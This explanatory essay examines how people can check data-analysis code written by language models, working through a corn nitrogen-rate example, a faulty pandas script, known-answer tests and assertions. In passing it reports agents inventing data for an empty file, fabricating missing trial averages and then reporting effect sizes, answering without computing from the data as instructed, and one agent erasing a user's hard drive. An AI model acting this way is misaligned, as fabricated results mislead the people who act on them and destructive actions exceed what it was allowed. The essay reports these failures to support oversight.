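# Human review of analysis code written by language models: which checks are needed and what they cannot catch

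## How a language model's analysis becomes a farm decision

When a language model writes code to analyse data, human review is a safeguard: a person checks the code before anyone relies on its result. Language models generate text, including program code. ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools now also run that code, so a person with a spreadsheet can ask a question in plain words and get back a fitted curve, a statistical test or a recommendation. OpenAI's *Data analysis* (2025), a training page which the company last updated in September 2026, says that ChatGPT "lets anyone analyze data easily and quickly", without advanced technical skills. But people without those skills are also the least able to tell whether the code is sound.

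How much an error in the analysis matters depends on how people use the result. An operational decision is one that someone carries out based on the analysis, such as a nitrogen rate, a spray date or an entrant's choices for a real plot in the University of Nebraska's farm competition. A wrong chart can be corrected later, but fertilizer can't be taken back out of the soil.

In a common safeguard, the model gives a stated approach before writing any code. This is a description of the data, steps, formulas and assumptions it will use. A person then does a pre-run reading, which means checking the generated code against the stated approach before running it. The result goes into use only after this reading.

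### A constructed example: nitrogen on 500 acres

This example is invented, and its numbers are round so that a reader can check them by hand.

A grower with 500 acres of corn wants to know how much nitrogen fertilizer to apply. The grower has run a strip trial, applying different nitrogen rates to long parallel strips of a field and harvesting each strip with a combine that carries a yield monitor, a sensor that logs grain flow. The trial produced two tables. One contains the yield-monitor points, each with a grain moisture reading, and the other contains the rates the applicator put on the strips. The grower gives both tables to a language model and asks for the most profitable rate.

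The code has to combine the tables first. A join does this by matching rows on a shared column, here a strip number, and a wrong match can duplicate or drop rows. The yields also need adjusting, because wet grain weighs more than dry grain and the US corn trade reports bushels at 15.5 percent moisture. That rule is a domain convention, a rule of a trade that general programming knowledge does not supply. With clean data in hand, the code fits a curve to yield:

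Y = a + bN + cN²

Here Y is yield in bushels an acre and N is nitrogen in pounds an acre. The coefficient b is positive and c is negative, so each extra pound of nitrogen adds less corn than the pound before it. Profit from nitrogen is the corn price times Y, minus the nitrogen price times N. It peaks where the last pound of nitrogen earns exactly what it costs, which happens when b + 2cN equals r, the nitrogen price divided by the corn price. Solving for N gives the best rate:

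N* = (r − b) / (2c)

If a = 90, b = 1.0 and c = −0.0025, with nitrogen at $0.60 a pound and corn at $4.50 a bushel, then r is 0.133 and N* is (0.133 − 1.0) / (−0.005), or about 173 pounds an acre, which yields about 188 bushels.

On the same curve, missing N* lowers profit by $0.01125 an acre times the square of the error in pounds. An error of 10 pounds costs about $1.13 an acre, or about $560 over the farm. An error of 50 pounds costs $28 an acre, or $14,000. Small errors cost little in this setting, so checks are useful mainly for catching large ones.

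Some differences don't come from mistakes, though. Another agronomist might prefer a curve that rises and then goes flat, and would get a different best rate from the same strips. The shape of the curve is a defensible choice, meaning an analytical decision that competent experts would accept even though another acceptable decision gives a different answer.

### From the question to the field

*Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, describes the usual sequence. ChatGPT reads the first several rows of an uploaded file to work out its columns and data types, and displays the file as a table. The user asks a question in ordinary language. ChatGPT writes Python code, runs it in a secure environment and returns the results, and each follow-up question builds on the earlier analysis. In this account, ChatGPT doesn't pause for a person to read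 the code before running it.

The grower's question can be vague. According to OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis*, a word like "analyze" or "compare" is enough to start an analysis, and ChatGPT merges data sets automatically when a question requires it. ChatGPT therefore joins the grower's yields and rates without being asked, and this is the step most likely to match strips with the wrong rates.

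An agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises its work over several steps. *DSAEval* (2026) tests agents on 641 data-science problems. At each step, the agent writes some reasoning and code, the environment runs the code, and the agent uses the resulting text, tables and plots to decide what to write next. Variables from earlier steps stay in memory. The agent finishes with a notebook containing all the code and a written report. *AgriWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent of this kind for farm questions, with tools for field boundaries, satellite images, soil maps, weather records and crop simulation. The paper warns that a minor mistake in coordinate systems, time windows or units can invalidate the final conclusion.

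By default, the user sees mostly a table, perhaps a chart, and a few paragraphs of text. In ChatGPT, the code is behind a "View analysis" button at the end of the response, according to a 2026 description by the online-course company Coursera. The code has already run by the time the user can open it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives software developers a fuller record through its code-execution service. Claude evaluates whether running code would help, and the developer receives each command and its output, followed by Claude's text. Whether the grower sees those commands depends on the application the developer builds.

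Agents also produce a lot to read. In *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), a test on a simulated company's records, agents called the model an average of 82 times per task with Claude Opus 5.5 and 23 times with GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer can hardly read all of such an analysis before it runs, because the agent writes its later code in response to the output of its earlier code.

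OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* advises users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and warns that ChatGPT may pick a method that does not match their intent on the first try. This review takes place after the code has run. Users who want ChatGPT to state its approach and let them read the code before it runs have to ask. The grower takes the last step, turning a sentence with "173 pounds" in it into a fertilizer order or an applicator setting.

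### What farmers and advisers do with these tools

The documented uses in 2025 and 2026 range from quick calculations to work with whole-farm data. In *AI in Ag*, Spiegel (2026) describes how Adam Baldwin, a Kansas farmer, wondered whether two trucks could do the work of three at harvest. Baldwin had the yields and truck weights and would normally have built a spreadsheet, but ChatGPT did the calculation in about a minute.

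The Packer's *Farmers Don’t Use AI for Answers — They Use It to Think Better* describes how farmers use AI with soil and spray data. Jeremy Jack, who leads the Silent Shade Planting Company, uploaded several years of soil tests, changed how the farm manages sulfur, and now links yield zones to the fertilizer applied there and the return on it. Jack also has the model review the farm's own work by double-checking every spray application, including rates, tank mix, nozzles and pressure. Rachael Sharp, in South Carolina, gives ChatGPT the product, location, acreage and tank size, and it calculates what to order.

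*Better Farming with AI* (Rathwell) profiles a four-week online course that teaches farmers to use language models for data analysis and to build custom software for their own farms. More than 600 people had completed it by June 2026, including Ryan Moore, an Arkansas crop adviser who manages data from more than 150,000 acres of corn, soybeans, rice and cotton. Moore reports that analyses that once took hours, or were never done, now take minutes.

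These are success stories, and several come from interested parties. Nick Horob sells the course he co-founded; Spiegel's article appeared in a John Deere magazine; Sharp was in an OpenAI commercial. Spiegel also cites a projection by the farm-technology company Farmonaut that 45 to 50 percent of the world's large farms use AI-driven technology, but that figure includes drones, satellite images and field sensors, and there is no separate figure for language models. The articles establish that people make operational decisions this way, but none of the three mentions anyone reading the generated code.

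*Leveraging Generative AI for Data Analysis in Farm Management* (Bailey, Castiblanco Rubio and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled demonstration. The team gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) files on machinery maintenance and farm finances, along with combined yield and soil maps. It found trends in fuel costs, compared the farm's finances with university benchmarks and ranked soil types by several years of yield. The team judged its performance generally strong but noticed that its assumptions varied slightly with the wording of the prompt. This is a concern in a tool that sets rates, because two neighbours with the same data could get different advice if they phrased the request differently.

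Horob told Rathwell that old weaknesses of these models, "like doing math, have been mostly solved." The evidence supports this for arithmetic, but extending it to the whole analysis risks over-trust, which means believing that the model errs less often than it does and so checking too little. Bart Peintner, who runs a farm-robotics company, described to Spiegel the more cautious habit of treating the tool like a new employee and trusting it only after seeing that it does the job. That works for jobs where the employer can see the result. A grower must wait until harvest to judge a nitrogen rate, and may not be able to judge it even then, because the grower never sees what the other rate would have yielded.

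### A crash, a silent error and the wrong question

Failures in an analysis differ mainly in who notices them. If the grower's code refers to a column named "moisture" but the table has "Moist_pct", the program stops with an error message. An agent reads the message and corrects the name, so the only harm is some lost time.

A silent error is a mistake that lets the code finish normally and return a plausible but wrong result. Suppose the code sets r to the nitrogen price and omits the division by the corn price, so that r is 0.60 instead of 0.133. The formula then returns 80 pounds an acre. The code runs without an error message, the fitted curve is correct, and the summary recommends a rate that a farmer could well apply. Applying 80 pounds instead of 173 loses $98 an acre, or $49,000 over 500 acres. Such errors are common among failures. *Fail Loudly* (2026) counted 405 normal-looking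 results among 580 failed runs of one data agent.

A silent error can come from the choice of statistical method even when the code works as intended. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer-genetics task in which the model had to test whether a tumour's number of mutations is associated with its purity. A few extreme points in the data create an apparent relationship. GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and reported a highly significant association. A rank-based test, which extreme values cannot dominate, finds no association.

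Some checks can make such errors easier to notice. An assertion is a line of code that stops the run when a stated condition fails, for instance when the joined table has more rows than the yield table. A known-answer test runs the code on data built to have a known correct result. For example, code run on yields generated from the curve above should return 173 pounds, so code that returns 80 has a fault somewhere. A reference result is a trusted result from outside the model, such as a hand calculation or the output of validated software, that a person can compare with the model's number.

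Code can also be correct but answer the wrong question. Suppose the model takes "best rate" to mean the rate with the highest yield, and the code correctly finds that rate, 200 pounds. The grower buys 27 extra pounds of nitrogen for less than two more bushels and loses $8 an acre, or $4,000 in all. *OR-License* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation projects, makes the general point that an executable program may faithfully implement a formulation that misrepresents what the client wanted, and that better execution would not correct the mismatch.

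Tomitsuka and colleagues describe a case from their simulated food-delivery company. The task was to cut $9.6 million from the yearly budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra did careful statistical work, found the zones and hours where bonuses bought the fewest courier hours, and cut there. But the company pays bonuses to avoid paying higher surge rates. Under the simulator's model of courier behaviour, the plan lost $86,281, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved $0.40 million. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out what the bonuses were for and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. A reviewer who checked only GPT-6 Astra's statistics would have found little wrong.

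### How often current models get it wrong

The error rate depends heavily on the task. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 404 statistics questions, many of them with data to analyse. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66.3 percent. DeepSeek-V3's score on the 198 practical questions rose from 53.5 to 85.4 percent when the researchers moved it to a stronger agent framework, the software around the model, so a low score does not always mean that the model lacks the statistical knowledge.

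*DSAEval* reports more favourable results, with scores of 8.16 out of 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.71 for GPT-5.2 and 7.31 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models did best on tabular data, the kind a farm keeps. Other language models awarded these scores, and 60 percent of the weight went to the reasoning and the code, so the scores are not error rates. An analysis can score well even if its final number, which the grower would act on, is wrong.

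P-Bench, developed by Miao and colleagues, is a set of 425 tasks from published research in economics, biology and medicine. The agent chooses a statistical test, computes a p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) and decides whether the effect is significant. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 92.9 percent of the easy tasks and 58.3 percent of the hard ones. When the p-value also had to be close to the reference, those figures fell to 64.7 and 30.5 percent. The agent therefore often reached the right conclusion with a p-value that was not close to the reference, though some of these differences may reflect defensible choices of method rather than mistakes, since the researchers accept that several procedures can suit one task.

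Those models are already old, but three studies from October and November 2026 cover a newer generation. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five sets of data questions, including KramaBench, which uses folders of untidy files, and DataClaw, which uses noisy business tables. *NIBench* (2026) asked agents to judge scientific claims from brain-imaging data. Tomitsuka and colleagues set 210 tasks on a data warehouse of 235 tables and counted a task as solved if it scored at least 95 points out of 100.

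| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench (Sourati and colleagues) | 82% | 81% | 79% |
| DataClaw (Sourati and colleagues) | 71% | 72% | 66% |
| Brain-imaging claims (*NIBench*) | 73.1% | 73.1% | – |
| Company warehouse, tasks solved (Tomitsuka and colleagues) | 34.8% | 27.6% | 28.6% |

On KramaBench, all three models beat the 77 percent that its creators recorded for humans. On moderately messy files, then, replacing the model with a person would not obviously reduce the number of errors. The warehouse is much harder, and Tomitsuka and colleagues caution that their test compares agents and does not estimate how they would do on a real company's data. The grower's two tables are much closer in difficulty to the moderately messy files than to the warehouse. The nearest farm figure comes from *AgriWorld*, whose agent answered 57.6 percent of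 its questions correctly, against 21.9 percent for text-only chat models without tools (labelled "Kimi/GPT").

Sourati and colleagues also found that, among wrong values agents gave after inspecting the data, about 40 percent came from selecting the wrong data, such as the wrong rows or column. Another 26 percent came from misreading documents or web pages, and 9 percent from computation. So Horob is largely right about the arithmetic, and the remaining errors are ones a calculator would not catch. In the nitrogen trial, examples would be leaving out a strip or using wet yields instead of dry ones.

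In the same study, GPT-5.5 scored 22 percent on KramaBench, mostly because it answered 89 percent of the questions without opening the files, although it was instructed to compute from the data. Across all seven models, answers were right in 44 percent of runs that used a tool and 7 percent of runs that did not. A user should therefore first check whether the model wrote any code to produce its answer.

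Access to the data does not always make a model more accurate. In *NIBench*, it raised Claude Opus 5.5's overall accuracy from 59.3 to 73.1 percent but lowered its accuracy on one of the three scientific questions from 75.0 to 66.7 percent. The model also claimed too much in 18 judgments and too little in 11, so confident wording in a summary is poor evidence that the analysis behind it is sound.

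There are four common views about how to check such an analysis before a farmer acts on it. Some people think a person should read the plan and the code before anything runs. Others would rely on testing what the code does, regardless of who wrote or read it. A third group would have another model do the review, hoping that it makes different mistakes from the first. A fourth thinks that checking code is too narrow and also wants safeguards around the decision, such as trying a new rate on a few strips before spreading it on 500 acres. These groups disagree on three questions of fact: whether the stated approach describes the code that runs, how many errors people find by reading, and which errors cannot be detected from the code.

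## The case for reading the plan and the code before running anything

Misunderstandings are easier to notice and correct before the code runs. If the model's plan gives the question as "the rate with the highest yield" and that isn't what the grower meant, the grower can correct it with one sentence. After the run, the same mistake affects a fitted curve, a chart and a recommendation, and someone has to notice it there before anyone can correct it.

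In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave 15 people who regularly analysed data a version of ChatGPT that could run code. Participants had to work out the model's assumptions from replies that averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. They used 36 of their 301 prompts to correct an assumption, often lost track of the earlier conversation, and asked for an undo button.

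A short prompt leaves many such assumptions open. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared repeated runs of one analysis task with a human's version. The generated code almost always had a valid structure, but it varied in how it sorted the data, treated missing values and selected records. These differences changed the size of the estimated slope and even its sign.

Some code also does harm just by running. If the script saves its "cleaned" yields under the name of the original file, the raw yield-monitor data is gone, however carefully the grower checks the result. Rabin (2026), in *It's Not Vibe Coding If You Check It*, tells fellow scientists not to let a model run shell commands (instructions to the operating system) by itself, and cites a news report about a Google agent that misread a request to clear a cache and erased a user's entire hard drive. The danger is greatest with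 agents that work on the grower's own computer. As a further protection, King, Abowd and colleagues (2026), in *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development*, recommend giving an agent the minimum access it needs, which protects files even when a reader misses the dangerous line.

Reading the code before running it also keeps the result from biasing the reviewer. A grower who has always applied 200 pounds of nitrogen will be glad to see an answer near 200, and may then read the code behind it less critically.

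A number that looks right is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) examined programs whose numerical result matched the reference. In a sample designed to represent one deployed system, an estimated 81.5 percent of these programs had performed the requested analysis, so nearly one in five had matched the reference without performing it. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins. Its script located the variable for cell area but left out the weighting for the share of land. The values still came within a few percent of the reference, and nothing in the finished figure revealed the omission. For this reason, Kuznetsov and colleagues want code checks before execution, along with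 assertions and adversarial review.

### The procedure

*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) advises scientists to think through the inputs, the expected outputs and a likely solution before the model writes anything, so that they have something of their own to compare with the code. The grower's note could be very short: match each yield to its strip's rate, adjust for moisture, fit a curve, and expect an answer between 120 and 220 pounds.

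1. Ask for the stated approach, and tell the model not to write or run any code yet.
2. Correct the approach, have the model write it out again in full, and save that version.
3. Ask for the code without running it, one stage at a time if it is long.
4. Trace each item in the approach to a line of code. Then work backwards and ask what every remaining line is for.
5. Look for lines that save, delete, download or install anything.
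6. Send back corrections, and read the changed lines again.
7. Run the code on a copy of the data.

Fritsche Lab's *Critical Eye*, a chapter on using language models to write health-research code, gives much of the same advice. It recommends reading the code line by line before running it, as if a junior colleague had written it, and matching each planned sub-task to the code. When the model is an agent, the reader should also inspect the commands it executed, the files it changed and any packages it added, and check whether it ran the tests or only reported that the code should work.

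Working backwards from the code matters because a model can carry out the whole plan and add something that nobody asked for.

This is what the stated approach should contain for the nitrogen trial, which now covers two fields with seven strips and 3,500 yield points.

| Item | What the grower's version should contain | Where to look in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The most profitable nitrogen rate at $0.60 a pound for nitrogen and $4.50 a bushel for corn | The final calculation |
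| Unit of analysis | One row per yield point; any margin of error must treat the seven strips, not the 3,500 points, as the sample | The table that goes into the curve fit |
| Tables and columns | Yield points: field, strip, wet yield, moisture. Rates: field, strip, nitrogen rate | `read_csv` and every column name |
| Joins | Match on field and strip, so that each point gets one rate and 3,500 rows stay 3,500 | `merge` and the columns after `on=` |
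| Filters | None, or each filter with its reason and the number of rows it removes | `>` or `<` inside square brackets, `query`, `drop`, `dropna` |
| Units | Bushels an acre at 15.5 percent moisture; pounds of nitrogen, not pounds of fertilizer product | Bare numbers such as 15.5 |
| Missing values | Stop, and report how many are missing in each strip | `fillna`, `try` and `except` |
| Formulas | Y = a + bN + cN² and N* = (r − b) / (2c), with c negative | `polyfit` and the arithmetic after it |
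| Result that would change the decision | The grower now applies 200 pounds, and will change only if the best rate is at least 15 pounds away | Nowhere; the grower keeps this |

The 15-pound margin in the last row is based on the cost of an error. On the grower's curve, a 15-pound error loses about $2.50 an acre. Writing the margin down before running the analysis makes it harder to change after seeing the result.

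People can easily approve a plan like this without thinking about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tried a remedy in writing tasks by making participants answer a short quiz about the assumptions behind at least one step of an AI's plan before they could continue. The grower can similarly ask what must be true for each row of the plan to work. For instance, the joins row works only if no strip appears twice in the rates table.

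### A short script with three faults

Suppose the North field had four strips, at 0, 60, 120 and 180 pounds of nitrogen, and the South field had three, at 120, 180 and 240. Strips are numbered from 1 in each field. Every strip has 500 yield points and crosses both good and poor ground, so half of its points lie 35 bushels above the yield curve used earlier and half lie 35 below. The moisture sensor failed in the 240-pound strip, where the grain's actual moisture was 20 percent. The best rate is still 173 pounds.

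The model returns this Python code, which uses the pandas library to handle tables:

```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

points = pd.read_csv("yield_points.csv")   # field, strip, wet_yield, moisture
rates = pd.read_csv("applied_rates.csv")   # field, strip, n_rate

df = points.merge(rates, on="field")

df["moisture"] = df["moisture"].fillna(15.5)
df["dry_yield"] = df["wet_yield"] * (100 - df["moisture"]) / (100 - 15.5)

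df = df[df["dry_yield"] > 120]   # clean yield data

c, b, a = np.polyfit(df["n_rate"], df["dry_yield"], 2)
price_ratio = 0.60 / 4.50
best_rate = (price_ratio - b) / (2 * c)
print(f"Most profitable rate: {best_rate:.0f} lb/acre")
```

The code runs without an error message, and its moisture formula, curve and profit formula are all correct. The faults are in the lines that prepare the data.

The line `points.merge(rates, on="field")` matches the tables on field alone. A reader should notice that both tables also have a `strip` column, which the join doesn't use. Each yield point in North therefore appears four times, once with each of North's rates, so corn that got no nitrogen also counts as corn that got 60, 120 and 180 pounds. The 3,500 rows become 12,500. If only the other two faults were corrected, the script would print 123 pounds, which is the least profitable rate on the fitted curve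 because the curve bends the wrong way. Using `on=["field", "strip"]` corrects the join.

Even the corrected join can lose data. By default, pandas keeps only the rows that match in both tables, so a strip missing from the rates table would vanish from the analysis. Third Bit's *Coding*, a set of teaching notes, suggests telling the model what should happen to unmatched rows and asking which type of join it used and why.

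The code uses `fillna` to replace missing moisture readings with 15.5. That value looks plausible because it is the trade's standard moisture, but it makes the next line treat wet grain as though it were already dry. This overstates the 240-pound strip's yield by about ten bushels an acre, which alone moves the answer from 173 to 191 pounds. A reader should check where the number in any `fillna` came from. Here, the grower could restore the right answer by entering a hand-measured moisture or leaving the strip out.

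Current agents do invent data in this way. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), every model that received an empty source file generated synthetic data and delivered a substantive report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was pooling results from weight-gain trials and could not read one trial's figures because they were in images. It made up the missing averages, then reported effect sizes and confidence intervals. The agent used some genuine values, and anyone who opened the script would have found the step labelled with the comment "we reconstruct BWG means assuming a control baseline".

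The line `df = df[df["dry_yield"] > 120]` is an undeclared filter that keeps only yields above 120 bushels. It should alarm a reader because it selects data by yield, which is what the trial measures. The comment beside it, "clean yield data", makes it look routine, and yield-monitor data often does need cleaning, but a low yield can result from a shortage of nitrogen as well as from a sensor fault. The filter removes 500 points, all from poor ground in the 0- and 60-pound strips, and raises the unfertilized strip's average from 90 bushels to 125. This makes nitrogen seem less effective than it is and lowers the answer to 156 pounds.

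With all three faults in place, the script prints 478 pounds, which is about twice the highest rate in the trial and more than anyone would apply. A grower who ran the code before reading it would complain, and the model would probably find the faulty join and correct it. The script would then print 189 pounds.

That looks reasonable and is close to what the grower already does. It is less than 15 pounds from 200, so under the grower's rule nothing changes. The moisture and filter faults stay in the script, and the farm keeps losing about $4,000 a year. People who debug from the result tend to stop once it looks right. A reader working through the table of items has no such reason to stop after the join.

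This example makes the procedure look more effective than it is, because each fault sits on a single line of a very short script and the reader already knows that there are three. Finding out how many such faults people catch in realistic code requires measurement.

### How analysts check this kind of work

The early evidence comes from models now long out of date, but it is about human habits, which have probably changed less. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave 22 analysts at a large software company the output of Code Interpreter, the forerunner of ChatGPT's data analysis. The analysts saw the model's explanation, code, answer and intermediate tables, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Most of the tasks contained a real mistake. In one, the model listed the top-rated Nivea products but missed everything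 under the brand name "Nivea Men".

In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts began with the procedure and tried to work out what the model had done. They rarely relied on the procedure alone, and repeatedly used the data tables to make sense of the code. On 31 occasions an analyst noticed a possible problem but had not yet confirmed an error, and on 17 of these the analyst turned mainly to the data. For example, the analyst who suspected the Nivea omission filtered the original table by brand and checked individual products.

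This partly supports reading first, since most analysts chose to start with the procedure. But they moved freely between code and data, and someone reading before the run has no intermediate tables or result to look at. That reader should at least open the input files beside the code. In the nitrogen example, a glance at the yield table would show the repeated strip numbers and the blank moisture column for one strip, which would make the join and the `fillna` look suspicious.

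Reading the model's explanation can also mislead. One of Gu and colleagues' analysts formed a wrong expectation of the answer from the explanation and code, then approved the analysis because the result matched it. This is a good reason to follow Bridgeford and colleagues in writing down one's own expectation before seeing the model's.

In their main experiment, Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether a better display of the plan helps. They compared two of their own tools with an ordinary chat tool. One showed the model's assumptions about each column, then a plan, then the code. The other went through the task in small steps, each with its own assumptions and code. Users could edit all of this. The 18 participants were all proficient in Python, and the researchers chose six tasks that the model, GPT-4 Turbo, always got wrong without help.

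Participants felt more in control with the two new tools and found checking easier. One said that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it", whereas editable ones made them more critical. But the tools made no significant difference to success or time taken. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while a mistake remained, 13 times with the chat tool, 10 with the full plan and 8 with the small steps. This happened less often with the new tools, but the differences are well within chance, and a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest benefit. So far, there is better evidence that editable plans make checking feel easier than that they make it more effective.

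Neither study tested reading both the plan and the code before running anything. Gu and colleagues showed people code that had already run. Kazemitabaar and colleagues let participants correct the plan before the model wrote any code, but their tools ran the code as soon as it was written, so participants always read it with its output in view.

Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed longer jobs, in which ten scientists analysed their own tissue images with Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientific analysis. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran. One wanted to stop it, "because I don't know what it's doing", and eventually opened the data in a familiar image viewer and concluded that the step had worked. All ten judged the results by inspecting images. A grower depends more on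 the method being right, because there is no picture of the correct nitrogen rate to compare the output with.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers supervise agents in four ways: they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work, and review the result afterwards. Reading the plan is only one part of this supervision. Tool makers have begun to add points where users can step in. According to a survey in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026), PantheonOS lets users review plans and give feedback before consequential work continues, and ProCARE lets them revise a study plan before the analyses that use it are run. *AdaLens* (2026) provides an interface for steering a long analysis while it runs, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) shows users other ways an agent could have analyzed the same data.

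These designs suggest how reviewers might still read code before it runs when an agent writes it. Reading once before the run works for a short script, but an agent writes its code as it goes, so the closest equivalent is to pause it before each important step, such as the join or the choice of curve.

### What official and academic guidance asks

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 largely agrees that the person who uses the code must understand it and take responsibility for it. The UK Government tells its developers to commit (record in the project) only code changes they understand, and holds them solely responsible for those changes. It also wants a human colleague to review the work, and recommends small commits so that reviewers aren't overloaded. The Home Office standard *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, last updated in March 2026, requires "suitably qualified and experienced people" to review and approve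 AI-assisted code before it goes live. Teams must also test the code and plan for failures that may not be obvious at first.

Hackett (2026) reports in *AI in analytics* that accountants have a similar duty. Since 2025, their ethical code has required them to understand any technology they use well enough to be confident in the quality of the work. Southampton RSG's *AI-Assisted Coding Practical Skills*, a course for researchers, warns that researchers will be held responsible for errors in code they did not understand. It adds that when the AI also runs the code, warnings may stay hidden and people may trust the output more readily.

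Most of this guidance doesn't require anyone to read the code before its first run. The government standards call for review before code reaches the main project or live use, but a developer may well have run it many times in a test environment by then. Fritsche Lab is unusual in telling researchers not to run generated code before reviewing it. The difference matters little in a software team, where a wrong result in testing harms nobody. It matters more for a grower, who has no test environment and may set the applicator using the first number the code produces.

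The guidance fits farming poorly in other ways too. Bridgeford and colleagues wrote their rules for reusable software and explicitly excluded one-off scripts, which is what most growers' analyses are. Growers also usually lack colleagues who can review their code, as government developers have. The advice from King and colleagues fits better because it is written for environmental scientists. They warn of silent errors and describe a wildfire project whose team made and tested explicit decisions about missing values. But they also recommend plots and summary tables, because these can expose problems that are hard to catch by reading code.

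### What the reader needs to know

Bridgeford and colleagues think people should be fluent in at least one programming language before they rely on AI to write code, because otherwise they can't spot subtle bugs. King and colleagues put knowledge of the subject first, and expect that framing a problem and stating one's intent precisely will become more valuable than programming fluency. If Bridgeford and colleagues are right, few growers could review the plan and code without help before running anything.

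Observations of analysts fall between these positions. More than half of the people Gu and colleagues studied were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming. One who had never used Python worked out how to do the task in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared that with the model's code and comments. Gu and colleagues concluded that someone can check an analysis without knowing Python, but must understand how to filter, sort, merge and aggregate data. Analysts who could not fully follow the code were less confident in their checks.

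A reader can also ask the model what a line does. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment, 13 of 18 participants did so at least once. One asked about a `fillna` call and learned that it replaced missing values with the word "Unknown", which the participant did not want. Asking helps people who only partly understand the code, provided the model's explanation is accurate.

Programming skill isn't enough to check the nitrogen script, however. A programmer with no experience of corn would probably catch the problem with the join, but might accept 15.5 as a sensible default and 120 bushels as a sensible cutoff. An agronomist would question both numbers but might not know that `on="field"` leaves out the strip. Few people know both pandas and corn, so a grower may do best to go through the twelve lines with a crop adviser and someone who writes code.

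## The case for testing what the code does

People who favour testing argue that code can read well and still be wrong, so the evidence should come from running it on data for which a person already has the right answer. Growers can do this check even though few of them can read pandas, because any grower can see that 156 pounds and 173 pounds don't match.

The programmer Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, considers silent errors more dangerous than crashes. People trust generated code too easily because it usually has good variable names, convincing comments and a logical structure. Willison still wants people to read the code, but writes that "no amount of meticulous code review" will prove that it does the right thing. Willison says automated tests can't prove it either, so a person also has to run the code and watch it work.

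Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from a research group at the Seattle cancer centre, gives another reason for testing that applies especially to data analysis. In most software, good code keeps running whatever the input, so models learn to fill gaps with default values and absorb errors. That suits a web server, but an analysis should stop as soon as it meets unexpected input. The `fillna` line in the nitrogen script is a typical case, because it lets the run finish even though a moisture sensor has failed. The guide recommends giving the agent a standing instruction that forbids silent fallbacks. The agent can overlook that instruction, but a failed assertion still stops the run.

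### Testing the nitrogen script

For a known-answer test, the grower needs two made-up files in the same format as the real ones. The grower uses the curve Y = 90 + 1.0N − 0.0025N² to calculate the yield at each strip's nitrogen rate, then enters those yields in the yield file. At the same prices as before, a correct script must return 173 pounds of nitrogen an acre. The grower can make both files in a spreadsheet, without using Python.

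How much the test finds depends on how closely the simulated data resembles data from a real field. The faulty script prints the following results for three simulated trials, where the right answer is always 173.

| Simulated trial | Script as the model wrote it | After correcting the join |
|---|---|---|
| Every point exactly on the curve, no missing moisture | 492 | 173 |
| Half the points 35 bushels above the curve, half 35 below | 672 | 156 |
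| The same, with moisture missing in the 240-pound strip, where the grain is at 20 percent | 478 | 189 |

All three trials reveal the error in the join. With the join fixed, the script passes on perfectly tidy data even though two faults remain. The `fillna` line has no missing values to fill. The filter removes the whole unfertilized strip, but the remaining strips lie exactly on the curve and are enough to determine it. Adding good and poor ground to the data reveals the filter error, and a gap in the moisture column is needed to reveal the invented moisture values.

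The last result is only 16 pounds from the right answer, so the grower should set a tight tolerance before running the test. A tolerance of one pound is enough because the high and low points balance. The grower should also repeat the test with a different curve. If b is 0.8 instead of 1.0, the answer should fall to 133, and a script with 173 written into it would fail. The test also detects code that answers the wrong question, because a script that looked for the highest yield would return 200.

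Passing the test does not show that corn in this field follows a quadratic curve, because the simulated yields were generated from one. A correct script that fits a curve with a flat top could fail the same test.

Assertions check the real data while the script runs. These would suit the nitrogen trial:

```python
assert points["moisture"].notna().all()     # above the fillna line
df = points.merge(rates, on=["field", "strip"], how="left")
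assert len(df) == len(points)               # 3,500 rows before and after
assert df["n_rate"].notna().all()           # every point has a rate
assert df["n_rate"].max() == 240            # highest rate in the trial plan

# after any filter
assert len(df) == len(points)

# after the curve fit
assert c < 0 and 0 <= best_rate <= 240
```

With the original join, the row-count check would stop the script at 12,500 rows. Repeating the check after the filter would stop it at 3,000. The moisture assertion has to come before `fillna`, because it would pass if it came after. A check that moisture lies in a normal range would also pass then, because 15.5 percent is an ordinary value. The last line rejects 478 pounds but accepts 189.

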